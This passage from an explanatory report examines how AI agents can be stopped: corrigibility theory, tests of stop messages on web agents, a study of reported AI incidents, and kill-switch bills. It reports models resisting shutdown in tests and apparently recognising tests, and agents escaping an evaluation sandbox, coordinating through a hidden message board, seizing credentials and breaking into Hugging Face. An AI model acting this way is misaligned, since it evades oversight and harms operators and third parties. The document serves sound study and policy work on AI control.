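*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar ranking, with the ordinary task last. It proves that an agent with this design would meet most of the original requirements for corrigibility in a single decision step. It also shows that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an obedient agent can still do harmful work and an agent that does good work may refuse to stop.

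### Giving an agent the goal of shutting down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), which builds on work by Goldstein and Robinson and others, discusses giving an agent the main goal of being shut down. The agent does useful work only because it can't yet achieve that goal. It would switch itself off when it became too capable, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

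The design puts the agent inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. They make the inner one weak on purpose, so that any capability they consider dangerous would let the agent escape it and reach the button. For example, if they worry about an agent gaining unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits.

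Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous agent under this scheme, but it needs four assumptions:

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Every dangerous capability lies above a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox | Developers overlook a capability |
| Developers test an agent between those two levels before building a stronger one | Capabilities jump past the gap |
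| That agent immediately escapes and presses the button | It delays, or pursues another goal that it picked up in training |
| Developers then stop building stronger agents | They strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on |

The last assumption is perhaps the least realistic. A company whose most capable agent keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to make the button harder to reach, and each time it does so, it weakens the protection. Conitzer raises this problem himself, along with the danger that people will come to depend on an agent that one day reaches the button and switches itself off.

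The safety valve also responds to capability, whereas most emergency stops respond to a fault. It would stay closed if the retailer's agent kept paying wrong refunds without gaining any new ability. Conitzer presents the idea as an addition to other safety measures and warns against relying on it alone.

### Stop messages tested on web agents

The theories describe idealised agents, so they can't predict how often a language model will halt when it reads a message telling it to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) measures this with the benchmark KILLBENCH, which tests whether a message on a web page is enough to halt a malicious agent that visits it.

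The benchmark has 550 malicious tasks, such as collecting people's personal details, and 250 harmless ones. The message always appears on the second page the agent visits, so every agent that gets that far reads it. The tests cover four types of agent:

- a standard agent that reads the page as text
- an agent whose instructions tell it to ignore stop messages in web pages
- an agent that also sees images of the page
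- an agent whose model has had its safety training removed.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of message: a direct command, a legal warning, a string of characters that a program had optimised to trigger refusals, and a message that a learning program had selected from 100 candidates. The last is meant to convince the model that its task is illegitimate.

The conditional halt rate excludes agents that refuse a malicious task before they see the message, because counting them would distort the results. If 40 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 30 of the remaining 60 halt as soon as they read the message, the raw halt rate is 30%, but the conditional rate is 30 / 60 = 50%. Agents that take a few more steps before halting don't count as successes.

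The next table shows how much the results depend on the model. Each halt rate is an average across all four messages and every type of agent that used the model. The figure for Grok-4.3 was calculated from the other published averages.

| Model | Malicious tasks run to the end with no stop message | Average conditional halt rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8% | 46.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 92.7% | About 42.5% |
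| Qwen3.6 | 60.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5, safety training removed | Not given | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.5% | 8.9% |

The highest single stop rate was 98.1%, for the learned message on a Grok-4.3 agent that could see images. If all 200 of the retailer's agents were faulty and read the message, about four would carry on at that rate, and 108 would carry on at GPT-5.2's average rate.

The agent's instructions also made a large difference. The direct command halted 62.9% of standard agents on average, but only 7.7% of those told to ignore such messages. The learned message halted 56.8% and 16.4%, respectively. Anyone who deliberately runs a malicious agent can add such an instruction, so these messages are least effective against the agents that websites most need to stop.

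Removing a model's safety training had a more selective effect. The legal warning halted 73.5% of standard GPT-5.2 agents but almost none of the agents without safety training. The direct command and the learned message still halted more than a third of the agents without that training.

### Stopping the wrong agents

A message that halts every agent is of little use to a shop that wants some agents to place orders. Lee and colleagues therefore tested each message on the 250 harmless tasks, using only GPT-5.2. Their "cost per kill" divides the drop in the completion rate for harmless tasks by the percentage of malicious tasks halted. For the learned message, this is (78.7 − 22.0) / 50.0 = 1.13, so the completion rate fell by 1.13 percentage points for each percentage point of malicious tasks halted.

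| Stop message | Average conditional halt rate, all models | Malicious tasks halted, GPT-5.2 (raw rate) | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 78.7% | Not applicable |
| Learned message | 47.1% | 50.0% | 22.0% | 1.13 |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 1.47 |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 31.9% | 1.6% | 2.42 |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 6.1% | 48.4% | 4.95 |

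All the messages disrupted harmless agents. The direct command stopped almost all of their work, and even the optimised string, which stopped hardly any malicious agents, cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 78.7% to 48.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest placing a message only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would limit the disruption, but the message would be no better at stopping malicious agents while sparing harmless ones.

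These figures come from a single run of each test. They measure whether agents halted, not how much harm the halts prevented, and a real agent may never load the page that holds the message. The results are also weak evidence of how agents respond to their own operators. A message in a web page comes from a stranger, and a well-designed agent should normally ignore such orders because attackers also use messages in web pages to hijack agents. As developers make their agents more resistant to hijacking, these stop messages will probably work less well.

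### Resistance in controlled tests

Some models have acted against their own shutdown in controlled tests. Thorstad accepts this evidence but doubts that it shows a general tendency, for several reasons. The most comprehensive study, by Schlatter and colleagues, used a single kind of task, in which a model that kept running would not have caused significant harm. After the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models.

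Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. Giving the models a reason for the shutdown had the same effect. This suggests that conflicting instructions caused at least some of the resistance, since the models had a task to finish and no clear instruction to put the stop first.

That explanation is reassuring about the models' motives, but less so for an operator in an emergency, because staff who are watching money leave the company may well write a short, ambiguous order and can't test several versions first. An operator can prepare by writing the stop order in advance, including the reason for the stop and its priority over the task, and testing it on each model the company uses.

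Artificial tests can also overstate how reliably a model will comply in real use if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Lee and colleagues point to audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found signs that the model recognised shutdown scenarios as tests without saying so.

It is also uncertain how far good behaviour in tests carries over to new situations. A pessimistic theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumes that training leaves an agent equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and that it does not limit what the agent values in situations it has never met. Under these assumptions, in a new situation with many ways to keep running and one way to shut down, most of those goals are better served by continuing to run.

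Thorstad rejects the assumption, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Current models often generalise in this way, so his criticism seems right. But they don't always, and an emergency stop needs a stronger guarantee, which supports Thornley's suggestion that developers include plenty of shutdown requests in training.

### Checking who sent the stop

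If an agent obeys every stop order, anyone who can send it text can switch it off. A customer could claim to be the retailer's head of security and order the agent to shut down immediately. If each needless suspension costs $5, a forged order that reaches all 200 agents costs the retailer $1,000, and the sender could repeat it every hour.

KILLBENCH shows that this concern is realistic. The GPT-5.2 agents doing harmless work had no reason to stop, yet a command from an unknown website ended nearly all of their tasks.

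Orseau and Armstrong say that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers have specified, such as by a digitally signed message. The control plane would sign each stop order with a secret key, and the agent program would check the signature with a matching public key. Someone without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, even if they know what a real order looks like.

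The order should also contain the agent's ID, the time and a number that the control plane uses only once. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a genuine order and send it again later.

The agent program has to do this checking, because a model receives only text and can't reliably distinguish a genuine order from a good imitation. Once the program has verified the order, it can stop calling the model. The program needs to tell the model about the order only if the operator wants the model's help closing its open cases.

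Websites have no such arrangement with the agents that visit them. Lee and colleagues regard their messages as a stopgap and call for an authenticated channel in which a site can state limits that agents must respect. That would help with agents from reputable companies, but the builder of a malicious agent could leave out support for it, and the site would still have to block the agent's requests.

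### Stops that need no cooperation

Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an example of a system that raises none of these difficulties. MuZero has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it, so whether it shuts down depends only on the people who run it, regardless of its preferences.

The retailer can't keep its agents as isolated as MuZero, because they need to reach customers and payment services. But it can put their off switch in a separate control plane that they can't access. A stop from there works whether an agent misunderstands the order, follows an attacker's instructions or has learned to avoid interruptions, so the operator doesn't have to work out which of these is true before stopping it.

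The control plane has to work even when an agent is looking for a way around it. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Perez concludes that research on resistance has made real progress but hasn't produced a robust solution. An agent with few permissions has fewer ways to reach the controls, and stopping it early gives it less time to find one.

A cooperative agent is still useful as a second line of defence. If the control plane failed in 2% of emergencies and agents ignored a direct order in 10%, both would fail in only 0.2%, assuming the failures were unrelated. But they may well be related, because an agent that disobeys a stop order is more likely to have tampered with the controls, so the real figure could be much closer to 2%.

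Cooperation also makes a stop more orderly. The retailer could immediately block every tool call that moves money, send the agent a signed stop order, and give it 30 seconds to write down its open cases and any promises it has made to customers. The control plane would then freeze the program whether or not the agent had replied. Because a faulty agent may make mistakes in its notes, staff should check them against the payment service's records.

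## What happened when real systems had to be stopped

In a study of about 1,400 incidents, Perez found that most AI systems that cause publicly reported harm are never stopped while they are causing it. The incidents involved all kinds of AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars, but few involved software agents. Three episodes from the summer of 2026 show in more detail how companies stopped agents and the models behind them.

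### Coding 1,400 incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Perez used the version from May 2026, which held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 of them to develop his questions and studied the other 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answered the same questions about every incident without access to each other's answers. The first question was whether AI was central to the harm, which excluded 187 incidents and left 1,213. The models then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Where they disagreed, Perez applied rules he had fixed before settling the full set, and he personally decided the disputed cases that involved autonomous systems or physical harm.

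Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. In the other 241, the stop came from one of five sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, usually by the developer | 76 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 |
| A government agency | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021 |
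| A court | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | None given |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | A Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022 |

The technical cutoff is the closest thing to a kill switch, and it was the rarest of the five.

Under Perez's rules, an apology, a later patch, a lawsuit or the withdrawal of a system once the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. This line is hard to draw consistently. In 2016, a Californian shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child. That didn't count as a stop, but it did count when Uber suspended its testing programme after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

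### What was missing

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing.

Missing authority means a way to stop the system existed, but nobody had the power to use it or make others use it. Perez's example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. People documented its errors and challenged it in court for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. Missing technology means somebody would have had to invent or build the stop, such as a sensor that could have detected the child in the robot's path.

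Authority was the missing element in 92% of the economic cases, 90% of the societal ones and 83% of the informational ones (such as deepfakes and defamation), but in only 20% of the cases of physical harm. Of the 51 physical cases that lacked the technology, 24 involved cars and robots. Another 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly self-harm or bad medical advice.

Perez also sorted the systems by autonomy. Systems in the most autonomous group pursued a goal over several steps and acted on the world with limited supervision. The next table combines his separate counts, and subtracting them gives the column for unused stops.

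| Autonomy | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an output only | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Acts autonomously | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In 47 of the 82 cases where an autonomous system was not stopped, a stop was available and nobody used it. Perez concludes that autonomous systems usually lacked the technical capacity for a stop, but that is true only of the other 35 cases. Better technology would have helped in the 47 only if it had made people more willing to act or had stopped the system without them.

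After allowing for the type of harm, Perez found that the odds of a stop were about three times as high for autonomous systems as for systems that only produce an output. He doesn't know whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because the systems are more dangerous. Autonomous systems may also be easier to regulate. A driverless car, for example, needs a permit that an agency can suspend.

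These results are weak evidence about software agents like the retailer's. Self-driving cars and patrolling robots count as autonomous systems here, and only six of the 30 cases in the table's last cell involved software agents. Resistance to a stop appeared in only two of the 1,213 incidents, one involving the Cruise robotaxi and the other xAI's chatbot Grok. In 2025, Grok kept bringing up a political theme unprompted despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

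### How reliable the figures are

The two models gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, 80% on what stopped the system, and 60% on whether a stop was possible. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)
        / (1 - chance agreement)

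what stopped the system:   (0.80 - 0.63) / (1 - 0.63) = 0.46
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions, so the models agreed only moderately on the first two and rather poorly on whether a stop was possible. He notes that kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

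The models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez checked 24 incidents on which both models had agreed and changed the coding of five. He had picked difficult cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower.

The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, counted as a legal gap because the main thing missing was judged to be a legal duty to remove it. But Perez's instrument also recorded that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical gap. If half of the 236 informational cases coded as legal were recoded as technical, the overall share of legal gaps would fall from 80% to 61%.

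The database also contains only reported incidents. If operators stopped nine out of ten faulty systems before any harm occurred, and nobody reported those nine, the database would contain only the tenth. It does include some near harms, but Perez couldn't determine how many. The 80% figure therefore describes known incidents and can't be used to estimate how often attempts to stop AI fail.

### The Hugging Face incident

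In July 2026, AI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of its models' hacking abilities. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send. About 700 of them joined the attack.

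OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board and also saw some disallowed internet access. A month later, on-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

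OpenAI intervened on 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the shared service. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC that night, agents reached the public internet by another route.

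The restart failed because OpenAI had fixed one weakness in the service but not the agents' tendency to look for others. The incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board. A trial with a few closely watched agents might have revealed the problem, but according to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands.

Several parties then stopped different parts of the activity, and each stop left something running:

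| Date | Who acted | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI | The compromised service and the agents' access to it | The models stayed in use, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later |
| 12 July | Unknown | Many of the agents, all at about the same time | Other agents kept running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | The agents' access to its systems | The remaining agents kept running at OpenAI |
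| 19–20 July | OpenAI | ExploitGym, including any new runs | Other work with the same family of models |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI | All work with that family of models | Other models |

The stop on 12 July may have limited the attack more than any deliberate action that week. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, because they had not discussed running out of budget at the same time. It did not examine the ends of their records to confirm this. Activity had therefore already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off the rest.

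### Who noticed, and how long attribution took

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the weaknesses the attacker had used to get in. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to block the agents from a customer's rented machine they had taken over.

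The agents had been inside for about two and a half days, according to a later timeline from Hugging Face. The last action it could recover was from the afternoon of 13 July. The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this intrusion took longer.

To investigate the attack, Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

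Hugging Face could revoke the agents' access without knowing where they came from, but it couldn't stop the agents. Some remained active after the lockout. One assumed the connection had failed because the service was overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered. Stopping the agents at their source required identifying it, which took another week.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

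On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems that at first seemed unrelated to the incident at Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of the credentials. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. According to The Record, OpenAI announced the incident publicly five days after Hugging Face did.

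Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The companies might have made the connection sooner if they had compared technical details on 17 July. Agent IDs that outsiders can read, like those Chan and colleagues propose, would have made this easier, provided the agents couldn't remove them.

### How long OpenAI's own stop took

The 19 July alert finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, but stopping it took much longer than pressing a button. The times below come from OpenAI's report.

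```
agents reach the internet again      8 July, 00:06
alert that led to the stop          19 July, 12:03   11.5 days later
responders begin stopping runs      19 July, 17:37   5.6 hours later
last known version shut down        29 July          about 10 days later
```

The agents had entered and left Hugging Face's systems before the alert, so the delay before it was by far the longest that mattered for Hugging Face. The 5.6 hours after the alert also mattered, because agents used that time to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. An agent also solved its hacking challenge three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

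The agents active on 19 July, some of which used a different internal model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Ending the earlier runs would not have removed that material, so when responders blocked the evaluation on 20 July, they also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

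Finding every copy of the research model took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later, it found and shut down another version that had been running with little traffic. With an inventory linking every running job to its model, OpenAI could have found this version at once. It has since been building tools to halt evaluations by type of work, agent or test, alongside its revised response procedure.

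OpenAI now decides separately for each type of work whether a model may run again, and sets conditions on network access, monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed off, and OpenAI moved the research model's files to restricted storage. It says the incident did not affect customers' data or the availability of its products.

Most of this account of the response comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood studied how the agents behaved, mainly between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs from their review, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their independent review therefore did not examine why staff let the evaluation continue in June or why the July stop took hours.

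### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune. As described, it did not cover other kinds of training or models customers were already using.

OpenAI went further in September, after the breach in which a model in training reached the internet and, by TechSpot's account, the company's kill switch failed. It paused training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause included agents that act through tools. Under that wording, OpenAI could still run less capable models and use its most capable ones to answer questions in text without tools.

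A company that can't reliably stop one training run has a stronger reason to pause all similar runs. Pausing training is also easier than pausing an agent in the middle of a refund, because no customer is waiting and engineers can save the partly trained model and resume from the same point later.

It is unclear whether the September pause has ended, or what OpenAI would have to show before resuming. The August pause lasted two weeks, but outsiders can't tell from its length whether OpenAI fixed anything. A published list of required corrections, like the one for the Boeing 737 MAX, would let them judge whether the company was ready to resume.

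### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government order covering only some of Anthropic's customers led the company to withdraw two models from all of them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

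Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and that the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

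Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. According to the headline of an Axios article that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, which was too little time to check each user. Employees of several nationalities may also share one business account. Much like a retailer whose 200 agents share one payment key, Anthropic could only block everyone or no one.

The withdrawal would also have stopped customers' agents mid-task if they relied on either model and their programs could not switch to another.

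The government cited national security and a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. A bypass is serious for a model that is good at finding security flaws, because the safeguards were the main difference between the public version and the restricted one. But the government has not published the order or disclosed a specific national-security finding.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

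Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the government's evidence, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing the danger as small. Its later fix gives both sides some support. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, so there was a real weakness, but the work took less than three weeks, which fits its claim that the weakness was narrow.

Perez points out that access returned in stages and that its return depended on evidence. The New York Times reported on 26 June that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that access was restored, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

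### The cases compared

The table treats Hugging Face's lockout and OpenAI's stop in July separately, because neither company could do the other's part.

| Case | Detection | Authority | Scope | Speed | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face lockout, July | Its own AI-assisted monitoring | Hugging Face, over its own systems | The agents' access to Hugging Face | About two and a half days after the intrusion began | Rebuilt machines and new credentials |
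| OpenAI's stop, July | A security alert, after earlier warnings | OpenAI | One evaluation, then a family of models | 5.6 hours from the alert to the first stops, about ten days to the last | Case by case, with new conditions |
| OpenAI's August pause | Came after the July incident | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Unclear | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | A monitor flagged a breach within 15 minutes | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Unclear, but the kill switch reportedly failed during the breach | Unclear |
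| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A demonstrated way around the safeguards | The US government ordered it, and Anthropic carried it out | Two models, for all users | A reported 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down | In stages over 19 days, after a new classifier |

The Fable and Mythos withdrawal was probably the fastest because Anthropic controlled access to both models and didn't have to identify which users posed a risk. Hugging Face and OpenAI first had to work out what was happening, and each had only part of the evidence. A faster switch at OpenAI would have saved hours on 19 July, but recognising the May and June warnings could have prevented the intrusion.

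## Who may order a stop, and who can carry it out

The US Commerce Department could order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only Anthropic could turn the models off. Conversely, an engineer at a cloud company may be able to shut down the retailer's computers in seconds, but a stranger's complaint about refunds doesn't give the engineer the right to do so.

A stop therefore needs both authority, which comes from a law, a contract or a person's job, and ability, which comes from control over software, credentials or computers. The table shows which of these each party involved with the retailer's agents has. The deployer is the company that puts an agent to use, here the retailer.

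| Party | What it can stop directly | Source of its authority | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model's replies, to one customer or to all | Its contract with the retailer | Refunds already in the queue |
| Deployer | The agent program, its tools and its credentials | Its control of its own business | Other companies' agents, even if they have the same fault |
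| Cloud provider | The computers the retailer rents | Its terms of service | Anything that runs elsewhere |
| User | Their own conversation, and any access they gave the agent to their accounts | Their rights over those accounts | Every other conversation |
| State | Usually nothing | Laws and court orders | Companies abroad, unless another state helps |

The state has the widest authority to order a stop but the least ability to carry one out, so it must rely on the other parties and send each order to the right one. Bengio and colleagues found that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that no single actor can ensure that agents are safe.

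A government can sometimes get a company to comply without formal authority. In June 2026, OpenAI protested but delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. According to Perez, the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements with AI companies. An executive order signed earlier that month recognised the risks of agents but did not specify who may order a company to halt one. Voluntary agreements work only while companies cooperate, and an emergency may begin when a company refuses to cooperate.

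### Rules in Europe and Asia

Some laws require a means of stopping a system but leave the decision to use it to others. In 1893, the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. Similarly, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

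Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This notice matters because a deployer can suspend only its own use. If fifty companies use the same faulty system and one suspends it, the other forty-nine carry on until they notice the fault or somebody warns them.

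Neither article would normally apply to the retailer's refund agents, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. If the retailer used the same software to reject job applicants, the software would need a stop button and the retailer would have a duty to use it. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

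South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. A service is broader than a model or a program, and several companies may run parts of it, so someone still has to decide what each company must do.

China's committee for national cybersecurity standards, TC260, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework that recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework is not legally binding, but it may influence later standards and regulators' expectations.

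Perez examined 40 instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None gives a complete account of how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The EU's stop-button rule also does not specify how to deal with a system that evades the stop, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

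In the refund case, the retailer could satisfy a stop-button rule by giving every employee a button that halts the agent program. But if the program had already passed work to another company's agents, the rule would not settle who had to contact that company or whether the company had to respond.

Perez proposes three measures to fill the gaps. Each party that can halt part of an agentic system would have to keep that ability in working order. Governments would gain emergency authority over infrastructure such as cloud computing. Supervisors and independent evaluators would get an enforceable right to see the evidence that a stop depends on.

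### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It was introduced in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company has duties under the bill only if it offers such a system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The retailer would fall well below that threshold, but the developer of its model might not. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

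The bill introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". But the bill only requires the department to consider slower output when it writes the rules, so the final rules could leave throttling out.

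The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
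- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum level of harm. A model that alters its own safety restrictions without permission would qualify even if it hurt nobody, so the government can act early. But an ordinary fault could also qualify, since an agent that keeps paying unwanted refunds is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main limit on an order is that it must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

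All four definitions exclude red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses) and other structured testing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was part of a test. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have had to decide whether the exclusion applied.

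A company that disagreed with an order would have to obey it first:

```
order takes effect                                day 0
last day to ask for reconsideration               day 2
last day for a decision (silence means refusal)   day 7
last day to petition the appeals court            day 60
```

Disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, 25 days of fines would equal the annual revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, or 2.5% of annual revenue for one that earns $20 billion.

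Another clause could excuse a switch that fails, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If OpenAI's switch failed in September because of such a defect, the company might have owed nothing as long as it fixed the switch in that time. This protects companies from fines over harmless software bugs, but it also reduces their incentive to test the switch before an emergency. A required annual drill would fix that, since companies would then discover most defects outside an emergency.

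### Other proposals in Congress

Members of Congress disagree about who should have the power to order a stop. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others, would give that power to the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could therefore act before any harm occurred, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires an incident first.

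Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul blocked it. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

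Paul's question shows why thresholds matter. The revenue test in Lieu's bill would exempt the doctor, but she could still lose the software if it relied on a large company's model and the government ordered that company to shut the model down.

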